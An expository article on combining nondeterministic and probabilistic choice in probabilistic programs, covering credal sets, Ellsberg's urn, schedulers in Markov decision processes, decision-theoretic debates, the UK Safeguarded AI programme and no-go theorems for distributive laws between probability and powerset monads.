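# Nondeterminism and imprecise probability in probabilistic programs

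## What do probabilistic and nondeterministic choice mean in a program?

A probabilistic program has the usual assignments and branches, plus commands that draw a random value with a stated probability, so two runs of the same program may end differently. People usually write such a program to describe a system, such as a network that loses messages or a sensor that misreads, and then calculate what the description implies rather than run it.

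Modellers often have no probabilities for what they want to describe, such as what a driver will do, where an attacker will strike, or how large an uncalibrated instrument's error will be. Some languages therefore also have nondeterministic choice, in which the program lists the options without giving their probabilities. A program with both probabilistic and nondeterministic choice describes a set of probability distributions, and a verifier (a tool that checks properties of programs) reports the worst case over that set. The size of the set depends on whether each unknown keeps one value throughout or is chosen again each time, and on what the chooser has seen by then.

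### Coins with and without a probability

A distribution p over finitely many outcomes gives each outcome x a probability p(x) between 0 and 1, and these probabilities add up to 1. A fair die gives each face probability 1/6. If each outcome x also has a payoff f(x), the expected value of f is the sum of p(x) · f(x) over all outcomes. For example, a fair die that pays its face in dollars has an expected value of $3.50. The probability of an event is the expected value of a payoff that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Tossing a coin that lands heads with probability λ, then drawing from p on heads and from another distribution q on tails, gives the mixture λp + (1 − λ)q.

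The command flip(p) returns true with probability p and false otherwise. The command observe(e) discards every run in which the condition e is false. Discarding these runs and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1 is called conditioning. In a standard puzzle, a family has two children, at least one of them a boy, and the task is to find the probability that both are boys. Two fair flips give four equally likely families. The observe command discards the one with two girls, and one of the remaining three has two boys, so the probability is 1/3.

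*noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026), a language for small discrete models, includes a command nflip() for choices without a probability. It returns true or false and may behave like flip(θ) for any θ from 0 to 1, inclusive. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) describes a similar command as a draw from an urn containing unknown numbers of balls marked "true" and "false", with a fresh urn for every draw.

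Here is a program with known probabilities only:

```
isRed   = flip(1/3)
isGreen = flip(1/2)
if isRed then return red
if isGreen then return green else return blue
```

It has one output distribution, 1/3 for each colour. Replacing flip(1/2) on the second line with nflip() leaves red at 1/3 but gives green 2/3 · θ and blue 2/3 · (1 − θ). Since θ can be anything from 0 to 1, the program now has infinitely many output distributions. Blue never comes up when θ = 1, green never comes up when θ = 0, and every other distribution is a mixture of those two extremes.

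### Ellsberg's urn

The altered program describes a famous urn from Ellsberg (1961), *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and one ball is drawn at random. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, change black and yellow to green and blue, and write the urn as essentially the program above. The probability of red is 1/3. The probability of green lies somewhere in [0, 2/3], and the probability of blue is 2/3 minus that of green.

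The distributions (1/3, g, 2/3 − g), with g between 0 and 2/3, form a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of distributions that are all considered possible. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a smallest and a largest expected value exist. A distribution over three colours can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certain red, certain green and certain blue, and the urn's credal set is a line segment across that triangle. Uncertainty that no single probability describes is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

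Suppose the draw pays 3 for red, 6 for green and nothing for blue. If green has probability g, the expected payoff is 3 · 1/3 + 6 · g = 1 + 6g, which ranges from 1 when g = 0 to 5 when g = 2/3. The lower expectation of the payoff is its smallest expected value over the credal set, which is 1, and the upper expectation is its largest, which is 5. The lower and upper probabilities of an event are likewise its smallest and largest probabilities over the set.

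One of the pair is enough to compute the other:

upper expectation of f = −(lower expectation of −f).

Bradley (2019), in *Imprecise Probabilities*, interprets the formula in terms of prices. The lower expectation is the most a cautious person would pay for the gamble, and the upper expectation is the least they would sell it for. Selling f is the same as buying −f. On the urn, −f has expected value −1 − 6g, which is at least −5, and changing the sign of this minimum gives back the upper expectation of 5. For events, the upper probability of A is 1 minus the lower probability of not-A.

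Lower probabilities do not add up as ordinary ones do. Green and blue each have lower probability 0, yet "green or blue" has probability 2/3 under every distribution in the set. For the same reason, it is a mistake to keep only the range for each colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out that separate ranges leave out the fact that green becomes less likely as blue becomes more likely, by the same amount. A bet that pays 6 on green and 6 on blue has an expected payoff of exactly 4, but adding the separate ranges for the two colours gives anything from 0 to 8.

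Ellsberg's interest was in how people bet. There are four bets, each with the same prize:

| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | green | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or blue | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | green or blue | 2/3 |

Ellsberg reported that people very frequently prefer I to II and IV to III. No single distribution fits these answers. If r, g and b are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring I to II requires r > g, but preferring IV to III requires g + b > r + b, and so g > r. A person who ranks bets by their lower probability gives exactly these answers, because the lower probabilities are 1/3 for I, 0 for II, 1/3 for III and 2/3 for IV. Learning that the ball is not blue reverses such a person's choice between III and IV, which is an early example of the trouble that evidence causes. The worst case here is over distributions, not outcomes.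 Ellsberg noted that all four bets can pay nothing, so a rule that looked only at the worst outcome would rank them equally.

The common textbook claim that "most people" bet this way is only roughly right. *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014) surveyed 40 experiments and found that on average about 57% of subjects avoided the unknown odds, though the share in single studies ranged from 8% to 93%. *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2018) replicated the effect for moderately likely gains, but not for losses or unlikely gains.

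Another experiment also counts against explaining the betting with credal sets. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) offered subjects a bet on white from an urn with 49 white balls in 100, or a bet on green or yellow from an urn whose mix of the two was unknown. Subjects would see two sample draws from the unknown urn before betting, and had to say in advance how they would bet after each possible result. A subject could plan to bet on the colour of the first sample whenever the two samples differed. Green-then-yellow and yellow-then-green are equally likely whatever the urn holds, so this plan wins half the time in those cases, which is better than the 49% chance from betting on white. Planning to bet on white after both of those results is therefore worse under every distribution in the set. Yet 17 of the 27 subjects did so, and one more chose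 a different plan with the same defect, so caution over a credal set cannot explain their choices. This matters less for program verification, because a verifier needs a bound that holds whichever distribution is the true one, however people bet.

### States, actions and schedulers

The usual model for a system that moves in random steps is the Markov chain, which passes from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), someone first picks an action in the current state, and that action determines the probabilities of the next move. A Markov chain is an MDP with one action, which is how *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) defines it.

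Gürtler and Kaminski use the example of a vehicle crossing a runway while a plane comes in to land. At each time step the driver goes either slow or fast, and the vehicle advances one place with probability 1/2 if slow and 3/4 if fast. Nobody knows how the driver picks a speed, so the program uses nflip for that choice. It uses flip for the movement, which has known probabilities at each speed.

A shortened version, in which the plane lands after two steps, can be drawn as three columns of circles. The left column has one circle, "short of the runway", where the vehicle starts. The middle column, one step later, has two, "short of the runway" and "on the runway". The right column has those two and "across". Each circle in the left and middle columns has two pairs of arrows leaving it, one pair for slow and one for fast. If the vehicle goes slow, it stays put with probability 1/2 and moves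 on one place with probability 1/2; if it goes fast, the probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4. The collision happens at "on the runway" in the right column.

A scheduler is a rule for making the nondeterministic choices, here by choosing a speed for each circle the vehicle may be in. Once the scheduler is fixed, only random moves remain, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain. The reachability probability is the chance that a run of this chain ever enters the target circle, and it depends on the scheduler.

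We find the largest probability of a collision by working from right to left. In the middle column, a vehicle already on the runway is most likely to be on it at landing if it goes slow (1/2), and a vehicle still short of the runway is most likely to be on it at landing if it goes fast (3/4). Going slow on the first step therefore gives 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 3/4 = 0.625, while going fast gives 3/4 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 3/4 = 0.5625, so the maximum is 0.625. Taking the smaller number at every choice instead gives a minimum of 0.3125. These are the upper and lower probabilities of a collision over the credal set of final positions that all the schedulers together produce.

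The figure of 0.625 depends on the driver checking where the vehicle is before choosing the second speed. A driver who had to choose both speeds before setting off could not get above 0.5, even with the same vehicle and the same speeds to choose from.

Replacing each nflip with a fair coin gives an average-case answer. The vehicle then advances with probability 0.625 at each step, and the probability of a collision is about 0.47. This is correct for a population of drivers who toss coins to set their speed, but one particular driver can make a collision much more likely. Gürtler and Kaminski warn that nothing limits the gap between the average case and the worst case. If a system fails only when twenty unknown coins all come up true, treating the coins as fair puts the probability of failure below one in a million, while the worst-case probability is 1.

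### Who settles the choice, and for whom

Programmers put nondeterministic choices into models for three reasons. The runway example illustrates only one, an environment whose behaviour nobody can predict.

Nondeterministic choice can also represent an unfinished design. A specification may allow a message to go to either of two servers and leave the decision to the programmer. Making that decision later, which is called refinement, removes options and so shrinks the set of possible distributions. The smallest value over a smaller set can't be lower, so a guarantee proved for the unfinished design still holds whichever allowed option the programmer chooses.

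The remaining reason is parallelism. Suppose one process sets a shared variable x to the result of flip(0.5) while another sets x to true. Then x ends up true with probability 1/2 if the coin-tossing process writes last, and with probability 1 if the other does. The operating system determines the order, which the program text doesn't specify. Such concurrency was one of the original reasons for combining probability with nondeterminism, according to *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism* (2025).

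All three appear in a program as a choice with no probabilities attached, but they differ in when someone makes the choice and on what information. The programmer picks a server once, before any random outcome is known. The operating system picks an order repeatedly while the processes run, and its choices may depend on what they have computed so far. An environment can be of either kind. A badly calibrated sensor has one fixed but unknown error, whereas a driver can observe and react. If a verifier assumes that the sensor's error can vary in response to the program, its bound is still valid, though perhaps looser than necessary. If it assumes that the driver's behaviour is fixed in advance, its bound may not hold, as the drop from 0.625 to 0.5 showed.

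A nondeterministic choice is demonic if it is resolved against the property being checked, and angelic if it is resolved in the property's favour. Demonic choice usually represents an outside agent beyond the programmer's control, and angelic choice a decision that the programmer or the controller makes. Whether the demonic answer is the largest or smallest probability depends on whether the event is bad or good. A collision is bad, so the demonic answer in the runway example is the maximum, 0.625. If the airport gave the driver instructions, the speeds would become part of its own policy, and the relevant answer would be the angelic one, 0.3125. Many real models contain both kinds of choice.

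### Two traditions

The mathematics of sets of probabilities developed in statistics and philosophy. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size, and the philosopher Isaac Levi argued from the 1970s for representing belief by a convex set of distributions. The theory got its name and much of its current form from Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the book collected and extended earlier work by Bruno de Finetti, C.A.B. Smith and Peter Williams. The theory mainly concerns what a person with limited evidence may reasonably believe or bet.

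Computer scientists arrived at much the same objects while working on program correctness. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan's *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems* (2005) defines a small language with both probabilistic and nondeterministic choice, and a calculus for the expected value of any quantity at the end of a run. *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) presents the calculus in two versions, a demonic one that yields the minimum and an angelic one that yields the maximum. Both work backwards through the program, as the runway calculation did, averaging at each coin flip and taking the smaller or larger value at each nondeterministic choice. McIver and Morgan's demonic value is a lower expectation in Walley's sense. Liell-Cock and Staton, whose language computes worst cases over credal sets, call the two approaches analogous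 and attribute the difference to motive, since they want to model what nobody knows, whereas McIver and Morgan wanted to prove programs correct.

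## Why not give every unknown a probability?

A modeller who does not know a probability can still assign one. Bayesian statisticians routinely put a probability distribution, called a prior, over everything they are unsure of, and revise it as evidence comes in. If this works for drivers, attackers and faulty sensors, then a language needs only flip, and sets of distributions add unnecessary complexity.

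### What a prior can express

A prior can represent the difference between chance and ignorance, although one complaint against priors is that they confuse the two. *Position* (2025), which argues for keeping them apart in AI, gives the example of a gambler who must pick one of several roulette wheels without knowing how any of them works. The difference also arises with coins. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, both land heads on the first toss with probability 1/2. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another head is still 1/2 for the fair coin, but 11/12 for the other. So a prior over models can express ignorance and determine how fast evidence should remove it.

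Priors are on weaker ground when the answer depends on how several unknowns are related. Suppose harm occurs only if ten unknown bits are all true:

| Assumption about the bits | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Ten fair coins | 1/1024 |
| One coin, every bias equally likely, tossed ten times | 1/11 |
| An opponent sets all ten with probability 1%, otherwise fair coins | about 1.1% |
| An opponent sets all ten | 1 |

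Ten fair coins and one coin of unknown bias flipped ten times both make each bit true with probability 1/2, yet harm is 93 times more likely with the single coin because its bias is fixed once for all ten bits. If each bit had its own bias, drawn afresh, the probability of harm would be 1/1024 again. A Bayesian can also allow for an opponent, but then nearly all of the resulting 1.1% probability of harm comes from the modeller's guess at how likely an opponent is.

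With ten nondeterministic choices, a verifier returns 1. Gürtler and Kaminski warn against replacing such choices with fair coins. They also consider analysing the program once for each way of settling the choices. That would be correct, but n choices can require up to 2^n analyses, so their tool computes the maximum directly.

There may also be no obvious prior to start from. Treating all possibilities as equally likely works for the faces of a die, but for a continuous quantity the answer can depend on which variable is treated this way. Suppose a vehicle covers 300 metres at a constant speed somewhere between 10 and 30 metres per second. If all speeds are equally likely, the probability that it is going slower than 20 metres per second is 1/2. If all travel times from 10 to 30 seconds are equally likely, that probability is 3/4. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document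 of a British research programme, gives a more general version of this problem as the essential reason for keeping nondeterminism. Some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability distribution, or even a standard measure of size from which to define a uniform one.

### Modelling people without predicting them

The best-known argument for nondeterminism in AI safety comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. Their approach has three components:

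- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the world model, so people need to be able to read the model and judge whether it is right. That is difficult when the model has to include human beings. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable. They add that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with roughly human abilities in every area. Anyone who used it to certify another AI system would have to worry about the model as well.

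They leave human behaviour nondeterministic. The world model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of which may involve chance. The verifier then checks the specification for every behaviour profile, which is a choice of one behaviour for each person. An example of such a model is "at each step the driver goes slow or fast". An auditor who can't predict any driver can still read this and ask whether drivers ever do anything else, such as reverse. The model only has to include what the driver actually does, and doesn't have to get the frequencies right as a probabilistic model would.

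Nondeterminism gives a looser bound, because the bound must hold for the worst behaviour in the set even if nobody ever behaves that way. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest mixing levels of rigour within one system rather than using nondeterminism for everything. For example, the models of the sensors could be much stronger than the models of the people.

They don't reject priors either. Their definition allows a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-author, favours the distribution, and the paper lists his 2024 proposals among the central examples of its approach. He proposes training a neural network to estimate how probable each theory of the world is, given the data. Considering several theories is a remedy for the confident errors that many machine-learning methods make in unfamiliar situations. Computing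 the probabilities exactly is usually infeasible, so the method depends on approximations that improve with more computation. Probabilities and nondeterminism can also be combined. In one plan in Dalrymple's thesis, a learned system estimates probabilities while a search looks for the worst values of the nondeterministic variables.

### What a worst case leaves out

Worst-case analysis doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. Suppose one controller for a car causes harm on 2% of trips whatever other drivers do. A second causes harm on 0.1% of trips among ordinary drivers, but on 3% if another driver is trying to cause a crash. The first controller has the better worst case. Yet if hostile drivers turn up on one trip in a hundred, the second causes harm on only about 0.13% of trips.

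Defenders of sets can reply that this set is larger than the evidence justifies. If the modeller has good grounds for saying that hostile drivers turn up on at most 1% of trips, the model should include that limit. The worst case for the second controller is then also about 0.13%, and the worst-case rule picks it. A set can therefore represent partial knowledge without an exact figure for hostile drivers. But somebody still has to defend the 1%, and the set fully includes a distribution just inside the limit while excluding one just outside it. Weighted sets of probabilities, to which Dalrymple's thesis refers readers, are one compromise, in which some distributions count for more than others.

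### Elga's two bets

Another objection is that people who reason with sets of probabilities make bad decisions. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) starts with a case that seems to favour sets. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No exact probability seems right for the next object being toothpaste, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems a better answer.

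Now take any claim H with that range. Someone offers two bets on H, one straight after the other, and announces both in advance:

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

Taking both bets guarantees $5, so refusing both is a mistake whatever one thinks of H. Someone who assigns H a single probability p never makes this mistake, because at least one bet always has a positive expected value. Bet A's expected value is 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 0.6. Bet B's is 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 0.4.

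With the range from 0.1 to 0.8, the lower expectation of A is −$5 (at p = 0.8) and that of B is −$7.50 (at p = 0.1). To a cautious person, each bet on its own looks worth refusing. Many decision rules proposed for sets of distributions are more permissive, and treat a bet as optional when its expectation is positive under some distributions and negative under others. Elga objects that these rules allow a person to refuse both bets.

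Elga then goes through the possible repairs. A person could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%, and so value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. But it would be odd for evidence too vague to fix a probability to fix a price. Alternatively, refusing A could narrow the range to 60–80%, which would make B attractive, but this changes a belief without any new evidence. A person could also plan to take B after refusing A, or judge the sequence of choices as a whole. Elga replies that for someone who cares only about money, taking or refusing B has the same consequences whether or not A was offered earlier, so refusing B can't be irrational in one case and fine in the other. He concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities.

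### Maxmin expected utility

The most successful reply uses maxmin expected utility, the rule from economics of choosing the option with the largest lower expectation. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) by weakening independence, a standard axiom of rational choice. Under independence, if you prefer f to g, you should also prefer a coin toss between f and h to the same coin toss between g and h, whatever h is. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h is a constant payoff.

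Ellsberg's urn shows why. A bet on green and a bet on blue both have a lower probability of 0, so a cautious person is indifferent between them. But tossing a fair coin to choose the colour wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, because fewer green balls means more blue ones. Under the standard axiom, a person who is indifferent between green and blue cannot prefer the coin toss to a plain bet on blue. The weaker axiom allows this preference because it covers only mixing with a constant payoff, which can't offset the uncertainty of a bet on green as a bet on blue does. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy their axioms ranks options by the lowest expected utility over some convex set of priors. The preferences determine that set uniquely unless the person is indifferent between all options.

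Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through how the rule handles Elga's bets. The person thinks ahead to the second offer and finds the lowest expected winnings in each case:

| | Take B | Refuse B |
|---|---|---|
| Having taken A | $5 | −$5 |
| Having refused A | −$7.50 | $0 |

If the person takes A, they will therefore also take B and gain $5 for certain, whereas if they refuse A, they will also refuse B and gain nothing. So they take A, then B. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepted that his argument does not defeat the rule, but pointed out that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

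Mahtani doubts that the reply works for real people, because it assumes that they can predict their own later choices. Someone with no exact probability for rain might accept a bet on a whim at ten o'clock and refuse the same bet at five past, so they could not work backwards from the second offer. The objection is fair for people, but it does not apply to software that computes lower expectations by a fixed rule.

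A verifier has to track whether two parts of a program depend on the same unknown. The two bets do, and together they always pay $5, yet their separate worst cases add up to −$12.50. Adding worst cases gives the wrong answer here, as it did for green and blue on Ellsberg's urn. But if the bets were on two unrelated events, each with a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, taking both could have an expected value of −$12.50.

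Elga's conclusion is about what a rational person may believe, and a safety bound does not depend on it. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two ways of using a set of priors. The first is to prefer an option only if it does at least as well as the alternative under every prior. The second, maxmin, is to rank options by their lowest expected utility. An engineer needs a rule such as maxmin to choose between two controllers when neither is better under every distribution.

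### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest effort to build languages for this purpose is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, its first director, set out in 2024 to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let an autonomous agent act only within limits that people had agreed and a machine had verified. He hoped to demonstrate it in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid or designing clinical trials.

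The programme has since changed course because AI models improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), he explained that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would probably soon arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning phase and moved its £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and runs until the end of 2027. According to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, by late 2026 it was putting £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure.

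Work on language theory has continued. ARIA's original call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, for an expected 10 to 16 awards. ARIA wrote that probability alone "lacks sufficient epistemological humility" and asked for languages that describe whole classes of probabilistic models. A system would count as correct only if the probability of harm stayed within an agreed limit for every model in the class. ARIA wanted world models to combine probability, nondeterminism and partiality (the possibility that a computation never finishes), and named credal sets as "an elegant baseline" for combining the first two. Ammann's thesis still calls for a framework that covers both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.

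Probability and nondeterminism are hard to combine. A monad is a mathematical account of how to run one effectful program after another. At a workshop in December 2023, researchers noted that the known monads combining probability, nondeterminism and partiality were not commutative, so swapping two independent lines of a program could change its meaning. The group met again in Birmingham in March 2024, and ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) lists "Commutative monads for imprecise probability" first among the topics. By then the researchers had found a commutative monad for probability and nondeterminism, and they discussed whether it could also handle learning from evidence. One suggestion was to name each nondeterministic unknown, though they had not settled how to implement the names or whether the idea would help in practice.

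## Why do probability and nondeterminism not combine directly?

A more basic difficulty than commutativity is that putting one of the standard monads for probability and nondeterminism inside the other does not produce a monad. This matters for verifying a program one piece at a time. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2025) relies on the usual rule for two commands in a row: if the first takes condition A to condition B, and the second takes B to C, then together they take A to C. The rule is sound only if the meanings of the two commands determine the meaning of the pair, as they do when those meanings are defined using a monad.

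### Two monads

A monad consists of a way to describe what a program may return and two operations, return and sequencing. Return describes a program that only returns a given value. Sequencing takes a description of one program and, for each of its results, a description of the program that runs next, and combines them into a single description. Adding a return before or after a program must not change its description. When three programs run in a row, combining the first two first must give the same description as combining the last two first.

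A distribution with finitely many outcomes describes a probabilistic program. Returning x gives x probability 1, and sequencing averages the next program's distributions, weighted by the probability of each first result. Suppose a program returns a or b with probability 1/2 each. After a, the next program returns c; after b, it returns c or d with probability 1/2 each. Sequencing gives c probability 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4, and d the remaining 1/4.

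The description of a nondeterministic program is the non-empty finite set of its possible results. Returning x gives {x}, and sequencing takes the union of the second program's result sets over all possible results of the first. If the first program may return a or b, and the second may return c after a, and c or d after b, the result is {c} ∪ {c, d} = {c, d}.

Neither monad records how a result came about. The probability 3/4 does not show that c can be reached in two ways, and the set lists c only once. So tossing a coin and ignoring the result is equivalent to not tossing it, and a choice between c and c is equivalent to c. This property, called idempotence, is why probability and nondeterminism do not combine directly.

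### Moving a choice in front of a coin

A program with both probabilistic and nondeterministic choice is naturally described by a set of distributions, one for each way of resolving the nondeterministic choices. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin, then chooses nondeterministically between a and b after heads, or between c and d after tails. Substituting the second step into the first gives 1/2 {a, b} + 1/2 {c, d}, which is a distribution over sets. To get a set of distributions, we have to move the nondeterministic choice before the coin toss.

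One way is to make the chooser announce a plan in advance, with one option for heads and one for tails. There are four plans, which give 1/2 a + 1/2 c, 1/2 a + 1/2 d, 1/2 b + 1/2 c and 1/2 b + 1/2 d. The pattern is that of multiplying out (a + b)(c + d), and a conversion that fits both monads properly is therefore known as a distributive law. The mathematician Jon Beck showed in 1969 that a distributive law is enough to make two monads into one. Zwart and Marsden (2020), in *No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws*, set out the conditions, which are four equations (two about return and two about sequencing) and a rule about renaming. Only three of these matter here:

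- Renaming the results before the conversion has the same effect as renaming them afterwards.
- If the set {a, b} is certain, it converts into exactly two distributions, "certainly a" and "certainly b".
- If every set has one member, there is nothing to choose, so 1/2 {a} + 1/2 {c} converts into 1/2 a + 1/2 c and nothing else.

### The ignored coin

The first line of the following program does nothing useful. The command choose(a, b) nondeterministically returns either a or b.

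```
coin = flip(1/2)
return choose(a, b)
```

Deleting the first line should make no difference. Without it, the possible distributions are "certainly a" and "certainly b". With it, the coin has already landed when the choice comes up, so the chooser can follow the plan "a on heads, b on tails" and produce an even mixture of a and b. The same calculation works for any two programs x and y. Write "x or y" for a nondeterministic choice between them, and px + (1 − p)y for running x with probability p and y otherwise:

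```
x or y
  = 1/2 (x or y) + 1/2 (x or y)                         add an ignored coin
  = (1/2 x + 1/2 x) or (1/2 x + 1/2 y)
    or (1/2 y + 1/2 x) or (1/2 y + 1/2 y)               distribute
  = x or (1/2 x + 1/2 y) or y                           tidy up
```

The first and last lines agree only if the even mixture was already among the possibilities for "x or y". Flipping a coin with any other bias p and ignoring the result adds the mixture px + (1 − p)y in the same way, so the possibilities must already include every mixture of x and y.

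Gordon Plotkin found an argument that no conversion can avoid this, even one cleverer than announcing plans. Varacca and Winskel published it, with credit to him, in *Distributing probability over non-determinism* (2006). In Zwart and Marsden's version, we start from 1/2 {a, b} + 1/2 {c, d} and suppose that some distributive law converts it into a set R of distributions.

1. Rename c to a, and d to b. The starting point becomes 1/2 {a, b} + 1/2 {a, b}, which is just {a, b} for certain, and converts into "certainly a" and "certainly b". Before the renaming, then, every distribution in R had all its probability on a and c, or all of it on b and d.
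2. Rename c to b, and d to a instead. The starting point again becomes {a, b} for certain. So every distribution in R has all its probability on a and d, or all of it on b and c. Together with step 1, this means that every distribution in R gives a single outcome for certain.
3. Rename b to a, and d to c. The starting point becomes 1/2 {a} + 1/2 {c}, which converts into 1/2 a + 1/2 c. So R contains a distribution with half its probability on a or b and half on c or d. That distribution does not give a single outcome for certain, which contradicts step 2.

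The exact theorem is that no distributive law converts distributions over finite sets into finite sets of distributions. (Plotkin's original argument used weights that need not add up to 1, which requires slightly weaker assumptions.) This leaves open whether return and sequencing operations not built from a distributive law could make sets of distributions a monad. Zwart and Marsden report that Dahlqvist and Neves showed in 2018 that no such operations exist.

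Zwart and Marsden also worked out which properties the argument depends on. One monad needs an operation on two inputs that is idempotent and commutative, meaning here that swapping the two inputs changes nothing. The other needs an idempotent operation. There are also some conditions on which variables can appear when an expression is rewritten. Even mixtures and nondeterministic choices both qualify for either role, so the theorem excludes four conversions at once:

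| From | To | Earlier history |
|---|---|---|
| distributions over sets | sets of distributions | Plotkin's argument |
| sets of distributions | distributions over sets | stated without proof in 2003 |
| sets of sets | sets of sets, with the layers exchanged | proved by Klin and Salamanca in 2018 |
| distributions over distributions | the same, with the layers exchanged | new |

The result for sets of sets corrected a distributive law that other researchers had published. The result is relevant to programs with both demonic and angelic choices, since these also form two layers of nondeterminism.

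The theorem does not cover a choice that looks up a fixed setting and runs x if it is 0 and y if it is 1. This choice is idempotent, but swapping x and y changes what it does. Named choices, discussed later, use this exception.

### Giving up an equation

Any repair has to give up something used in the calculation with the ignored coin. Varacca and Winskel keep the distributive step and give up the idempotence of probabilistic choice. They replace distributions with indexed valuations, which are weighted lists in which the same outcome may appear more than once, so "1/2 a, 1/2 a" differs from "1 a". Varacca (2003) explains in *Probability, Nondeterminism and Concurrency* that indexed valuations record in more detail where the program made its probabilistic choices.

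With the ignored coin, choosing between a and b now gives the three lists "1/2 a, 1/2 a", "1/2 a, 1/2 b" and "1/2 b, 1/2 b". Without the coin, it gives "1 a" and "1 b". The contradiction disappears because the two programs no longer count as equal. However, deleting an unused coin toss, as any sensible compiler would, now changes the program's meaning. But the lists describe exactly what a scheduler can do if it can use the program's coin tosses but can't make its own, which may be what the modeller wants.

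*Combining probabilistic and non-deterministic choice via weak distributive laws* (Goy and Petrişan, 2020) gives up a different equation. A weak distributive law drops one of the two conditions about return, and *Combining Weak Distributive Laws* (2020) notes that it keeps the other three equations. Here, the dropped condition is the one that made {a, b} with probability 1 convert into only two distributions. Goy and Petrişan's law lets the chooser pick any distribution over the members of each set, then averages these distributions, so {a, b} with probability 1 converts into every mixture of a and b.

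As a result, adding a return to a program, which should do nothing, now adds all the mixtures of the program's possible distributions. Convex sets already contain those mixtures, so they don't change. If we keep only the convex sets, the monad laws hold again, and the result is the convex powerset, the semantics that gives each program a convex set of distributions over its results. Researchers had used convex sets this way since the 1990s, but Goy and Petrişan derived them from a general construction, so they no longer looked ad hoc.

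The construction also works in other settings. Bonchi and Santamaria (2022), in *Convexity via Weak Distributive Laws*, replaced probabilities with more general weights and again got a form of convex closure, the operation that adds the mixtures. *Weak Distributive Laws between Monads of Continuous Valuations and of Non-Deterministic Choice* (2024) shows that Plotkin's argument also applies to the richer structures needed for loops and continuous quantities, and constructs weak laws for them. *Monotone weak distributive laws over the lifted powerset monad* (2025) gives a law for probability and nondeterminism in compact Hausdorff spaces, which include closed intervals of numbers, but proves that no laws of the same kind exist in many other settings.

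### The convex powerset

An element of the convex powerset is a non-empty convex set of distributions, made up of all the mixtures of some finite list of distributions. Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli (2020), in *Presenting convex sets of probability distributions by convex semilattices and unique bases*, proved that each set has exactly one smallest such list, which consists of its corners. A computer can therefore store an infinite set as a finite list.

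Return x is the set whose only member gives x probability 1. For sequencing, let S be the set for the first program, and K(x) the set for whatever runs after result x. Pick any distribution d from S. For each result x that d allows, pick any distribution e(x) from K(x). Then average the e(x), each weighted by d(x). The answer is the set of all distributions obtainable in this way:

{ sum over x of d(x) · e(x), for any d in S and any e(x) in K(x) }.

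In the program with the ignored coin, heads and tails both lead to the same set K. Picking one member of K after heads and another after tails produces a mixture of the two, which K already contains because it is convex, so the coin adds nothing to K. *A trustful monad for axiomatic reasoning with probability and nondeterminism* (2021) makes the general point that probabilistic choice can be idempotent only if the sets are convex.

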